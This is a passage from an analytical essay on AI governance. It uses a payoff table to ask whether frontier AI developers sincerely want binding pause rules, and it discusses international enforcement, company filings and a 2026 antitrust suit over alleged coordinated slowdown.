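If a binding rule takes 2 points from any developer that races, each developer does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. It gets 3 points instead of 2 if its rival holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if its rival races. Both developers therefore hold back, and each gets 3 points. A developer with these preferences can race as hard as possible while there is no rule and still sincerely ask for one that would stop it.

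In practice, there are more than two developers, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get all of them to agree on how to pace the technology. Someone also has to impose the penalty. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, argues that complying governments could not enforce a pause against a large and powerful state, even if they could reliably detect the violation. When the group tried to create a neutral body for tracing cyberattacks, it found that getting rival states to commit was harder than working out what to do. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that Anthropic's June paper on a verified pause never uses the word "China", although no global pause could work without Beijing.

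That paper and Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus both include the condition that rivals also slow down. Because investors can sue over a prospectus, the condition's inclusion there is some evidence that Anthropic meant it. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic wants the condition met, because a company can honestly disclose a condition that it expects nobody to meet.

### Why a sincere company should still ask

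A company can use the payoff table to justify racing, but not to justify leaving the rule out of its filings. A developer that gets 1 without the rule and would get 3 with it should want governments to know that, and asking for the rule takes only a sentence.

A developer that expects to win, and therefore values a race at 3.5, would not want the rule to pass. But it would race just as hard as a developer that values mutual restraint more, and could give the same speeches, so customers and competitors could not tell the two apart. Their requests to governments are one of the few places where they should differ.

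A sincere developer might still keep quiet if asking for a binding rule were risky. Suppose a clear request raises the chance of the rule by one percentage point. The rule is worth 2 extra points to the developer, so the request is worth 0.02 points. A 2% chance of a reprisal that sets the developer back 1 point would cancel that benefit. Companies that need the Trump administration's goodwill to release their models may reasonably worry about a reprisal. But this excuse is weak for 2023, when the White House was interested in regulation, and the worry should not stop a company from asking the EU or the UN.

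Anthropic could answer that it has been asking for the means to make restraint possible. In his June essay, Amodei proposed an American regulator and then called for a coalition of democracies with compatible safety standards, which is a level 2 request. Members would share advanced chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, and the coalition would gradually admit other countries that met its standards. The export controls Anthropic requests in its filings would give such a coalition some of its bargaining power. But a company that only wanted to win the race would ask for the same controls. Only a request for limits that also bind Anthropic would distinguish the two motives, and its October draft bill contained no limit on the pace of development.

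### The antitrust suit

Competition law gives executives another reason to be careful. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in a federal court in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

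Much of the alleged coordination took place in public. The complaint relies on Amodei's essay of 12 September and the favourable responses that Altman, Musk and Hassabis published the same day. It also treats the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement as an earlier stage of the agreement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Friendly replies to an essay are much weaker evidence of a deal than a secret contract. Still, a company's lawyers could sensibly advise an executive against telling rivals "we will slow down if you do", and it is hard to express conditional support without saying something similar.

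Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested that the government mediate discussions between companies or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Congress may not grant one, since Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

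The lawsuit is a weak reason to leave international oversight out of a filing. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually, asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or requesting an antitrust exemption. American courts also generally protect such requests to government, even when competitors make them together. Legal caution should therefore make executives say less in public about slowing down together, while companies can still ask for more in their submissions. Critics suspect the opposite, that companies ask for less in their filings than their executives do in public.

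The suit also came too late to explain any filing from 2023 or 2025. It could have affected OpenAI's proposal for international standards, which the company published three days after the suit. The proposal left out the shared rule on slowing or stopping that Lehane had wanted on 9 September. But OpenAI was asking the US government to lead the work on standards, so it had little antitrust reason to omit the rule.
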